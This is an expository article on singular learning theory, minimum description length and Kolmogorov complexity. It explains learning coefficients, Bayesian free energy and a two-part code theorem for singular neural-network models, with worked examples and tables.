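# Singular learning theory, minimum description length and simplicity bias

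## Code length, program length and the volume of good parameters

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, replaces the parameter count as the measure of a model's complexity. Under the minimum description length principle, which comes from data compression, the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

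Researchers have turned to all three to help explain why neural networks generalise at all. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recalls two results of Zhang and colleagues: large networks can learn randomly assigned labels without any training errors, and 2n + d parameters are enough for a two-layer network to reproduce every possible labelling of n points in d dimensions. So the number of parameters cannot explain why networks trained on real labels do well on fresh data. A common proposal is that networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to favour simple functions or algorithms among those that fit the data. This proposal has little content without a specified measure of simplicity, and the candidate measures have quite different definitions. They share the idea that a short description corresponds to a large volume, which is easiest to see in coding theory.

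### Probabilities as code lengths

A code assigns a string of bits, the codeword, to each possible message. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut a stream of bits into codewords without separators. For the letters A, B, C and D, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, and the stream 0111010110 can only be decoded as ADABC.

A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves the exact limit, known as Kraft's inequality. Whole numbers l₁, l₂, … are the codeword lengths of some prefix code if and only if the sum of 2^(−l) over all of them is at most 1. The proof matches each codeword of length l with an interval of length 2^(−l) between 0 and 1. For example, the codeword 110 corresponds to the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.110, which fill an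 interval of length 1/8. Because no codeword begins another, the intervals never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the sum is at most 1, intervals of the required lengths fit side by side starting from 0, longest first, and the first l binary digits of each interval's left end give its codeword.

A codeword of l bits therefore occupies a share 2^(−l) of the unit interval, and its length is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. For any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code in which message x has length −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole bit. If the four letters have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, as in the code above. The average length is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every letter the same length.

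If the letters are in fact equally likely but the sender keeps the same code, the average code length rises to 2.25 bits per letter, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one the code was designed for, and it is never negative. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Rounding matters little because a sender who encodes a long message as one block loses at most one bit to it in total, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

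Conversely, a code for a set of hypotheses defines a prior over them, because its code lengths L(u) give weights 2^(−L(u)) that sum to at most 1. An appendix to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this to turn a complexity measure into a prior.

### The minimum description length principle

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) formulates it as the idea that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them. The oldest way to make this precise is the two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H in L(H) bits, then sends the data D in the code that H defines, which takes L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H) bits. The best hypothesis minimises the sum. When fitting a curve to noisy points, a polynomial of very high degree makes the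 first part very long and the second very short, while a straight line does the reverse. The sum is usually smallest at a degree in between.

One of Grünwald's examples shows why a parameter adds to the code length. He models a sequence of 10,000 bits, with four times as many 0s as 1s, as tosses of a coin that shows 1 with probability θ. With θ = 1/5, encoding the data takes about 0.722 bits per toss, or 7,219 bits in total. But the receiver does not know θ, so the sender also has to state it and must choose how precisely to do so.

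- With 100 evenly spaced values to choose from, naming one takes 7 bits. The nearest value is off by at most 0.005, which lengthens the data part by about one bit.
- With only 10 values, naming one takes 4 bits, but here the best available value is 0.25, and the data part grows by about 100 bits.
- With 10,000 values, naming one takes 14 bits, and the extra precision recovers one bit at most.

For n data points, the sensible grid has about √n values, so encoding the parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For a model with k parameters, the same reasoning gives (k/2) log n. Grünwald and Roos give this term for the two-part code and the other standard codes of MDL theory, if the model is regular, as defined below.

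L(H) is a problem because, as Grünwald notes, the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a very short one under another. For example, a sender who expects coins with θ = 1/5 can reserve a one-bit codeword for that value. The procedure is therefore arbitrary unless some further principle fixes the code for hypotheses.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One solution is to allow every description that a computer can execute. We fix a universal machine, which can simulate any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt. (Many textbooks write K(x), but we use K for the excess loss.) For convenience, we require programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can determine from the program itself where it ends. The programs then form a prefix code and satisfy Kraft's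 inequality. Bédard shows that this requirement changes the complexity of an n-bit string by at most a constant multiple of log n.

A string of 2,500 copies of 0001 has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A string of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

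C(x) depends on the choice of universal machine. But if U and V are two such machines, a program for either one also runs on the other when preceded by an interpreter of fixed length. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, a result known as the invariance theorem. How much the choice of machine matters in practice depends on the size of the constant. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same on all such machines. For a string of fifty bits, a difference of hundreds of bits would exceed the length of the string itself.

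A second, more serious limitation is that no program can compute C(x) for every x. If one existed, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string of complexity above some bound B and print that string. This longer program would need a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ B bits to specify B. For large B that total is far less than B, which contradicts the string having complexity above B.

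Upper bounds, on the other hand, are cheap. For every computable distribution P,

C(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + C(P) + constant,

where C(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) derives the inequality from the obvious strategy: describe P first, then encode x with it. The right-hand side is a two-part code, so every successful compression bounds the program length from above. The gap can be huge. If the 10,000 tosses came from a short pseudo-random generator with a short seed, C(x) would be a few hundred bits or so, while the coin model would go on reporting more than 7,000.

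### Models, excess loss and singularities

A neural network is given as a point in a continuous space of parameters, rather than as a program or an entry in a list of hypotheses, so a measure of its complexity has to start from that space.

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions p(x | w), one for each setting w of d adjustable numbers. In a network, w is the list of weights, and the parameter–function map sends each w to the function the network computes. The loss of w is the average of −log p(x | w) over the true distribution of the data. By the coding correspondence, this loss is an average code length per data point. The excess loss K(w) is the loss of w minus the loss of the best parameter. When some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, K(w) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Encoding n data points with w instead of the best parameter takes nK(w) extra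 nats on average.

Bayesian statistics adds a prior φ(w), a probability density that describes how plausible each parameter w is before any data arrive. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability w assigns to the data, rescaled so that the total is 1. The total before rescaling is the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The negative logarithm of the evidence is the free energy, which is also a code length because the averaged distribution defines a code.

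A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. It is singular if either condition fails. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher information matrix is the matrix of second derivatives of K. In a regular model, K therefore curves upwards in every direction around the best parameter.

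The smallest network with a hidden layer is already singular. Suppose it has one input x, two weights and the output w₁w₂x plus Gaussian noise, and the true output is noise alone. With suitable units, the excess loss is K = w₁²w₂². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best parameters form a cross made of the two axes. When w₂ is zero, changing w₁ has no effect on the loss. Levine describes the same effect in larger networks, where if one weight matrix has a column of zeros, the matching row of the preceding matrix doesn't affect the output. Directions or curves along which the loss hardly changes are called degeneracies. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the classical theory of MDL assumes a regular model, so its (k/2) log n term does not carry over to networks.

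### The volume law

In the coin example, the price of the parameter depended on how many values the sender had to distinguish, and hence on how large a range of θ was good enough. Singular learning theory makes the same measurement without a grid. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and it matters only through the logarithm. The law holds when K is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point, when the parameter space is closed and bounded, and when the prior is smooth and positive. (Networks built from the popular ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, do not in general meet the first condition.)

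Four small cases show what the numbers mean. In each, the prior is uniform and every parameter runs from −1 to 1.

For K = w², the good parameters lie between −√ε and √ε. They make up a fraction √ε of the interval, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For K = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with K ≤ ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The square has area 4, so the disc's share of it is (π/4)ε, and λ = 1. Each further parameter of a regular model adds 1/2 to λ, so a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

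For K = w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. By symmetry, one quadrant is enough. For w₁ below √ε, every w₂ from 0 to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger w₁, only w₂ up to √ε/w₁ qualifies, and integrating √ε/w₁ from √ε to 1 adds ½√ε log(1/ε). The share is therefore √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the point where the two axes cross.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the condition K ≤ ε means |w₁|w₂² ≤ √ε. If w₂ is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ qualifies, which contributes ε^(1/4) to the share. Larger values of w₂ contribute the integral of √ε/w₂² from ε^(1/4) to 1, which is ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The total share is 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

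The last two columns of the table turn the shares into bits by taking −log₂ V(ε).

| Excess loss K | Prior mass V(ε) | λ | m | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| w₁² + w₂² | (π/4) ε | 1 | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The first row is the coin example again. With n = 10,000 data points, the useful tolerance is about 1/n, and half the binary logarithm of 10,000 gives 6.6 bits. Among the three models with two parameters, specifying a good parameter at ε = 10⁻⁸ takes 27 bits in the regular model and fewer than 6 in the most degenerate one. Urdshals and colleagues use this assignment of short codewords to large regions to build a two-part code for singular models.

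Real loss functions are rarely products of powers. The general law rests on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which shows that a change of coordinates turns any analytic K into such a product near each point. For example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the bowl w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²), in which only the factor u² can vanish. The substitution also multiplies areas by |u|, which raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1, in agreement with the disc. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for networks of practical size, but λ is at most d/2 when the model can represent the true distribution, and it is often far lower.

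### The local learning coefficient

Training ends at one particular parameter w*, so the relevant quantity is usually the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent in the same volume law restricted to parameters near w*. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the points (½, 0) and (0, ½) both have zero excess loss. K behaves like w₂⁴ near the first, so the LLC there is 1/4, and like w₁² near the second, where the LLC is 1/2. If the model is a small network with output w₁w₂²x, both points compute the zero function, so two parameters that compute the same function can have different LLCs. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the local ones.

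Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They run gradient descent with added noise from w*, using a penalty to keep the parameters close to w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, where n is the number of data points and β is an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the loss confines the sampling. If the volume grows like ε^λ, the sampled excess loss ε has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε). The mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, where the true λ is known. For other large networks there is usually no known value to check the estimate against, and Urdshals and colleagues report that it changes with β, although in principle it should not. They therefore trust comparisons between checkpoints of one model, under fixed settings, more than absolute values.

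### Three separate questions

The claim that a network with a low learning coefficient has found a simple algorithm needs its own support, and so does the further inference that training prefers simple algorithms.

Code length, free energy and the logarithm of prior mass are closely related by construction. Theorems can establish how closely they agree and under which assumptions.

It is much less clear whether a low learning coefficient means a short program. The coefficient is a rate, defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, and it depends on the architecture and the chosen parameter. Program length is a fixed number of bits that depends on a reference machine. The two definitions don't imply that both quantities rank solutions in the same order.

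Whether trained networks favour low learning coefficients or short programs depends on the training method. Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Levine lists it as a central open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions the way the posterior does.

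## Bayesian evidence and the penalty on complex solutions

Bayesian model comparison penalises complexity even when simple and complex models have equal prior probability. The penalty comes from the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on a model's parameters. This penalty grows with the number of parameters in a regular model and with the learning coefficient in a singular one. The same calculation can be used to rank competing solutions within a single network.

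### The Occam factor

The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets add up to 1. A flexible model can fit many data sets, so it assigns less probability to each than a rigid model assigns to the few it allows.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates the penalty on complex solutions with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number equals the previous one plus a fixed integer. Another is that x is followed by cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. This rule reproduces the sequence exactly when they are −1/11, 9/11 and 23/11. MacKay lets the first number and the added integer take any whole value from −50 to 50, so the arithmetic rule gives the data a probability of 1/101², or about 0.0001. The cubic rule spreads its prior over all fractions with numerators in that range and denominators up to 50. Very few of these have the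 required values, so it gives the data a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The evidence for the arithmetic rule is therefore about forty million times greater, although both rules can fit the data exactly.

For a model with a continuous parameter, the evidence is roughly the probability of the data at the best-fitting value multiplied by an "Occam factor". If the prior is uniform over a range of width σ, and only values within a narrower range of width s fit the data, the factor is s/σ. If σ is 100 and s is 1, the factor is 1/100, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6 nats. A parameter that the data hardly constrain lowers it by almost nothing. The penalty therefore depends on how precisely the parameters must be set, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to it. The penalty also depends on σ, which is why MacKay insists on priors with a total probability of 1. With an infinitely wide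 prior, the factor would be zero for every model.

### Laplace's method and where it fails

Let w₀ be the best parameter, Lₙ(w) the average loss of w on the n data points, and Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) its excess loss on those points. The free energy is then

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The first term measures fit and the second is the complexity penalty. To see how the penalty grows, we ignore sampling noise for now by replacing Kₙ with its average K.

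In a regular model with d parameters, Laplace's method gives the answer in a few steps. As n grows, exp(−nK) becomes negligible except near w₀. There K is approximately ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of K at w₀. Changing to the coordinates u = √n(w − w₀) removes n from the exponent and multiplies the integral by n^(−d/2). What remains is a Gaussian integral, equal to (2π)^(d/2)/√(det H). The penalty is therefore

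(d/2) log n + ½ log det H − log φ(w₀) − (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term grows with n. Keeping that term and dropping the others gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, keeps the other terms and interprets the determinant as a measure of robustness, with a model doing better if a larger volume of its parameter space describes the data well.

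In a singular model, the derivation fails at the Gaussian integral. If H has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite result, although the true integral cannot exceed 1. This happens because the quadratic approximation is flat in one direction and the integral extends infinitely far along it.

The problem is sometimes easy to fix. For K = w⁴, substituting u = n^(1/4)w gives a penalty of ¼ log n instead of ½ log n. If the best parameters form a smooth curve, Balasubramanian suggests using position along the curve as a separate coordinate, so that the flat direction contributes only a volume.

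This fails where such curves cross, as the two axes do for K = w₁²w₂². At the point (a, 0), the Gaussian across the axis has a width proportional to 1/(|a|√n). Adding up these widths along the axis means integrating 1/|a|, which diverges at the origin. In the exact integral, the width cannot exceed the size of the parameter space. This limit cuts off the divergence at |a| ≈ 1/√n and leaves a factor of log n. The penalty is therefore ½ log n − log log n plus a constant.

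### From the volume law to the free energy

Sumio Watanabe's result covers all these cases without a Gaussian approximation. The quantity exp(−nK(w)) depends on w only through the excess loss, so one can sort the parameters by their excess loss t and add up e^(−nt) over the prior mass at each level. Differentiating the volume law gives the density of prior mass at level t, approximately cλ t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1). Substituting t = s/n gives

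∫ exp(−nK) φ dw ≈ cλ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) ds.

The last integral does not involve n. Taking the negative logarithm and adding back the fit gives

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Rₙ,

where Rₙ is a random term that stays bounded as n grows. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which returns the Laplace result, and the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Hironaka's theorem gives coordinates in which K is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the prior mass has a density proportional to a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). A single coordinate contributes a volume of order ε^((h_j+1)/(2k_j)). The smallest of these exponents is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with a coordinate v, where c = ab(bv − 1), turns K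 into a²b⁴(v² + 1) and multiplies the volume element by |a|b². The exponents are 2/2 = 1 for a and 3/4 for b. The other coordinate systems needed to cover the space give no smaller exponent, so λ = 3/4, half of the 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

We still have to account for sampling noise. With real data, nKₙ(w) equals nK(w) minus a random term of size about √(nK(w)). The parameters that matter have nK(w) of order 1, so the noise there is also of order 1 and changes Rₙ but not the terms that grow with n. Troiani and Murfet (2026) list the conditions for this argument in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The volume law's conditions still apply (an analytic loss, a compact parameter space and a smooth, positive prior), but the log ratio f(x, w) = log p(x | w₀)/p(x | w) must now be analytic in w, not only its average K. Apart from technicalities, two conditions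 are new. The data points must be independent draws from one distribution, and the model must have relatively finite variance, meaning that the average of f² is at most a constant times K(w).

The last condition keeps the noise in proportion to √(nK). It holds whenever some parameter reproduces the true distribution or the model is regular. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, warns that it generally fails otherwise, and that the free energy then behaves differently. Networks trained on natural text or images are singular and almost certainly cannot reproduce the true distribution exactly, so applying the formula to them is an extrapolation.

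### Competition between solutions in one model

The evidence is an integral over the parameter space, so it splits into a sum of contributions from separate regions. The posterior probability of a region is its share of that sum. If region j contains one solution with loss L_j and local learning coefficient λ_j, the same derivation gives it a free energy of about

nL_j + λ_j log n,

and the posterior favours the region where this is lowest. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller coefficient gains on the other by a factor n^(Δλ), where Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. This is the case that Levine describes. When the losses differ, a simpler solution can lead for a long time and still lose in the end, because n grows faster than log n. Balasubramanian anticipated such "phase transitions" between robust and accurate solutions within a single family of models.

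Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per data point and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has no excess loss and a coefficient of 50. The table leaves out multiplicities, bounded terms and the loss they share.

| Data points n | A: 0.001n + 10 log n | B: 50 log n | Lead of A in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 345 | 275 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 461 | 358 |
| 100,000 | 215 | 576 | 360 |
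| 527,000 | 659 | 659 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,138 | 691 | −447 |

A lead of 360 nats means posterior odds of e³⁶⁰ to one, so A has almost all the posterior probability until n is about 530,000. The switch to B is then abrupt. Near the crossing, each further data point shifts the log odds towards B by about 0.0009 nats on average, so about 11,000 points take the odds from 150 to one for A to 150 to one for B. Sampling noise makes it less certain where the crossing falls. If A's predictions are close to the true probabilities everywhere, the random part of the difference in fit is about 32 nats by then, which can easily move the crossing by 35,000 points in either direction.

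The posterior can favour one solution while another predicts better. Watanabe shows that the average loss of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds that of the best parameter by about λ/n. Applying this to each region separately gives 0.001 + 10/n for A and 50/n for B. B predicts better once n exceeds 40,000, yet the posterior favours A for nearly half a million more data points. This is because the evidence, as MacKay explains, is the product of the probabilities of successive data points, each predicted from the earlier ones. B's poor early predictions therefore still count against it long after it begins to predict better.

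The example assumes that the variance condition holds in A's region. This is an additional assumption because A does not reproduce the true distribution. The example also describes the Bayesian posterior, which gradient training might not follow.

### The bounded term and the prior

The leading terms determine which of two solutions has the lower free energy only when n is large enough. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that they differ from the true free energy by an amount of constant order. This amount does not depend on n, but it may be large. If two solutions have equal loss, coefficients that differ by Δλ, and bounded terms that differ by Δc in the opposite direction, the solution with the smaller coefficient has the lower free energy only once n exceeds e^(Δc/Δλ). With Δλ = 1 and Δc = 30 nats, this threshold is about ten trillion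 data points.

A solution with a smaller λ can have the higher free energy until n is large enough, even in a model with one parameter. Take a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, and compare the excess losses K = (10w)⁴, which has λ = 1/4, and K = w², which has λ = 1/2. The first loss rises so steeply away from its minimum that the second has the lower free energy until n is about 9,000.

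In the regular formula, the prior contributes −log φ(w₀) to the bounded term, so the penalty is larger for a solution where the prior density is low. In a singular model, the prior density along the most degenerate part of the set of best parameters has the same effect.

The crossing also depends on the width of the prior. Suppose the loss depends quadratically on 20 weights around A and on 100 around B, and does not depend on the other weights. The coefficients are then 10 and 50. Making a uniform prior ten times wider in every direction adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the penalty for each constrained weight, or 46 nats for A and 230 for B. The coefficients stay the same, but the crossing moves from 527,000 data points to about 724,000.

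The choice of prior can change λ. Jeffreys' prior weights parameters by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and Balasubramanian shows that this amounts to treating all distinguishable distributions as equally likely. The determinant is zero at singularities, so the prior density is zero at the degenerate solutions. Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. The advantage of degenerate solutions therefore depends on a prior that spreads its probability over parameters rather than over distinguishable distributions.

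### What the penalty measures

The penalty on a solution is, up to a bounded amount, the negative logarithm of the prior mass of nearby parameters whose excess loss is below about 1/n, where n is the number of samples. This negative logarithm is also a code length, and it depends on volume in a particular parameter space.

The network with output w₁w₂²x shows how much this matters. Its predictions depend only on the product θ = w₁w₂², which ranges from −1 to 1 when both weights do. Using θ as the only parameter would give the same set of functions. With a uniform prior on θ, the zero function has λ = 1/2, and values of θ within 0.01 of zero have a prior mass of 1%. With a uniform prior on the two weights, λ is 1/4 and the same values have a prior mass of 19%. The two-weight parametrisation devotes far more of its space to functions near zero, although the zero function itself is no simpler.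 Urdshals and colleagues deliberately accept this dependence on the parametrisation. In their account, a hypothesis is simple relative to the biases of the model that expresses it.

The free energy formula does not establish whether solutions with large volume are also simple in other senses, such as having a short program or a mechanism that people can understand. Levine poses a test case as an open problem, in which a network with one hidden layer must add two numbers modulo an odd number p. Some exact solutions have a readable form, in which each active neuron handles waves of a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a bounded region containing such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest local learning coefficient has this form. The first nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

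## Theorems on code length for singular models

The free energy is also a code length, which Rissanen called the stochastic complexity of the data relative to the model. Its complexity penalty grows like λ log n. A 2025 theorem establishes the same penalty for a code that specifies a single distribution, which is closer to storing a trained network.

### The mixture code

Averaging a model over its prior gives a single distribution over whole data sets, the Bayesian mixture:

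p̄(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | w) ··· p(xₙ | w) φ(w) dw.

A sender and a receiver who share the model and the prior can both compute p̄. The code built from p̄ encodes the data in −log p̄ nats, which is the free energy Fₙ by definition. *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2012) treats stochastic complexity and free energy as the same quantity, apart from a term that does not depend on the model.

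A mixture code's message is slightly shorter than a two-part code's because it does not specify a parameter. If the prior is a list of weighted hypotheses, the two-part code uses only the largest term of a sum, while the mixture uses the whole sum. For the sequence of 10,000 bits with 2,000 ones, a uniform prior on θ gives a mixture code of 7,226 bits, which is 6.6 bits more than the 7,219 needed when the receiver knows that θ = 1/5. The grid of 100 values needed up to 8 extra bits.

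The sender can also encode the points one at a time. After each point, both sides update the posterior and average the model over it to get a predictive distribution for the next point. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 1 and the prior on θ is uniform. The predictive probabilities of the three symbols are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12. The mixture assigns the whole sequence probability ∫ θ(1−θ)² dθ, which is also 1/12. The two always agree because the probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of each point given the earlier ones. Choosing the model with the shortest code therefore means choosing the one whose predictions of each point from the earlier ones were best overall, an insight Grünwald and Roos trace to Rissanen and Philip Dawid.

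### From redundancy to prediction error

The redundancy of a code is its extra length over the code built from the true distribution. If the true distribution is in the model, the average redundancy of the next symbol is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution. This is the expected prediction error. Writing G(n) for this error after n points and F(n) for the average total redundancy, Yamazaki and Watanabe obtain

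G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n).

If F(n) = λ log n, the difference F(n + 1) − F(n) is λ log(1 + 1/n), or about λ/n. Conversely, summing λ/i from i = 1 to n gives about λ log n. Each doubling of the data therefore adds λ log 2 nats, or λ bits, to the total. A model with λ = 100 accumulates 100 bits of redundancy between the 1,000th and the 2,000th data point, and another 100 between the 2,000th and the 4,000th.

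A bounded term in F(n) can hide large errors at rare points, so inferring the error at a single point from the total needs care. Suppose the error were λ/n everywhere except at points 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where an extra 1/k² is added at the k-th of these points. The additions sum to less than 1.7 nats. Yet at point 2²⁰, roughly the millionth, the addition is 0.0025 nats, about 26 times the normal error for λ = 100. Grünwald and Roos note that results on cumulative error imply very little about any individual point. For Bayesian prediction, Watanabe derives the λ/n error separately, so it does not have to be inferred from the total.

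### The classical results

For regular models, λ = d/2, and two classical theorems describe the redundancy. In the 1980s Rissanen proved a lower bound. Whatever code the sender uses, its average redundancy is at least about (d/2) log n for all parameters except a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. In 1990 Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron calculated the average redundancy of the mixture code up to a vanishing error:

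(d/2) log(n/2πe) + ½ log det I(w₀) − log φ(w₀),

where I(w₀) is the Fisher information matrix at the true parameter. This is the Laplace penalty with an additional −d/2, which comes from sampling noise. The best-fitting parameters fit the sample better than the true ones by d/2 nats on average, and the mixture code benefits from this.

We can check the formula on the coin. With n = 10,000, θ = 1/5 and a uniform prior, it gives an excess of 5.9 bits over the code for the true θ. The mixture code was 6.6 bits longer than the code for the best-fitting θ. The two figures differ by 0.7 bits, or half a nat, because the code for the best-fitting θ is on average that much shorter than the code for the true θ.

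The Clarke–Barron formula, like Laplace's method, fails at a singularity. There, Watanabe's free energy formula gives the mixture code a redundancy of λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded random term. This left open whether a code that uses only one distribution from the model could do as well. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Daniel Murfet warned against presuming a fundamental connection between the simplicity bias of Bayesian neural networks and description length until someone had worked out MDL for singular models. Urdshals and colleagues then proved a first theorem of this kind in a project led by Murfet.

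### A two-part code for singular models

The theorem states that there is a two-part code whose redundancy is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term,

for every true distribution q in the model and data drawn independently from q. Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity at q. The construction of the code does not use q, λ or m.

The sender and receiver first agree on a tolerance ε and a finite grid of distributions from the model. Every distribution p in the model must have a grid point p* with D(p‖p*) ≤ ε, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the grid consists of distributions, all parameters that compute the same function share a grid point.

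Each grid point p* then gets a codeword of length log[Vol(W)/V*(ε)], where V*(ε) is the volume of the parameters whose distributions lie within ε of p* and Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space. Grid points with a larger V*(ε) therefore get shorter codewords.

In the earlier example, the network's output is w₁w₂²x, and θ = w₁w₂². A grid of θ values from −1 to 1 with a spacing of 0.02 is fine enough for ε = 10⁻⁴. A code that gave each of the roughly 100 grid points the same length would use 6.6 bits per point. The volume code uses 2.4 bits for θ = 0, 7.9 bits for θ = 0.5 and 10.9 bits for θ = 0.9.

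To send the data, the sender finds the best-fitting distribution p̂ in the model, names the grid point p* closest to it, and encodes the data with p*. The redundancy has three parts:

Rₙ = log[Vol(W)/V*(ε)] + nD(q‖p*) + noise.

The first is the code length needed to specify p*. The second is the average extra code length from encoding the data with p* instead of q, and the noise is the difference between the actual and average extra code length for these data.

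The proof sets ε = a/n for a constant a. Watanabe's theory shows that D(q‖p̂) is of order 1/n even in singular models, and rounding to the grid adds an error of the same order. The second part is therefore bounded with high probability. So is the noise, because the variance of log q/p* is at most a constant times D(q‖p*), and n points with a divergence of order 1/n have a bounded total variance. (The inequality behind this last step applies to a distribution fixed in advance, while p* depends on the data. With a suitably spaced grid, only a bounded number of grid points lie that close to q, so the bound can cover all of them at once.)

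A coarser or finer grid would make the message longer. If naming a grid point to tolerance ε takes length λ log(1/ε) and the inaccuracy adds nε to the data part, the total is smallest at ε = λ/n, which is 10⁻⁴ for λ = 100 and n = 10⁶. A tolerance ten times larger shortens the name by 332 bits but can lengthen the data part by about 1,300. A tolerance ten times smaller lengthens the name by 332 bits and shortens the data part by at most 130.

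What remains is the size of V*(ε). The volume law describes the parameters near the fixed distribution q, but p* moves as the data accumulate. The proof therefore compares the two volumes. If every outcome has probability at least δ under every distribution in the model, the divergence is close to a squared distance:

½‖p − q‖² ≤ D(q‖p) ≤ ‖p − q‖²/(2δ).

The divergence therefore obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant factor. When p* is within ε of q, the set of parameters within Cε of p* contains the set within ε of q and is contained in the set within C′ε of q, where C and C′ do not depend on ε. By the volume law, the volumes of both sets around q have the same exponent, and constant factors in ε add only constants to the logarithm. So the name of p* has length λ log(1/ε) − (m−1) log log(1/ε) plus a bounded term, and substituting ε = a/n gives the theorem.

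### The size of the saving

With n = 10⁶ data points, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has a redundancy of 500 log₂ 10⁶, or about 9,970 bits. A singular model of the same size with λ = 100 has a redundancy of about 1,990 bits. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) gives the general difference as (d/2 − λ) log n, which is the amount by which the Bayesian information criterion over-penalizes a singular model.

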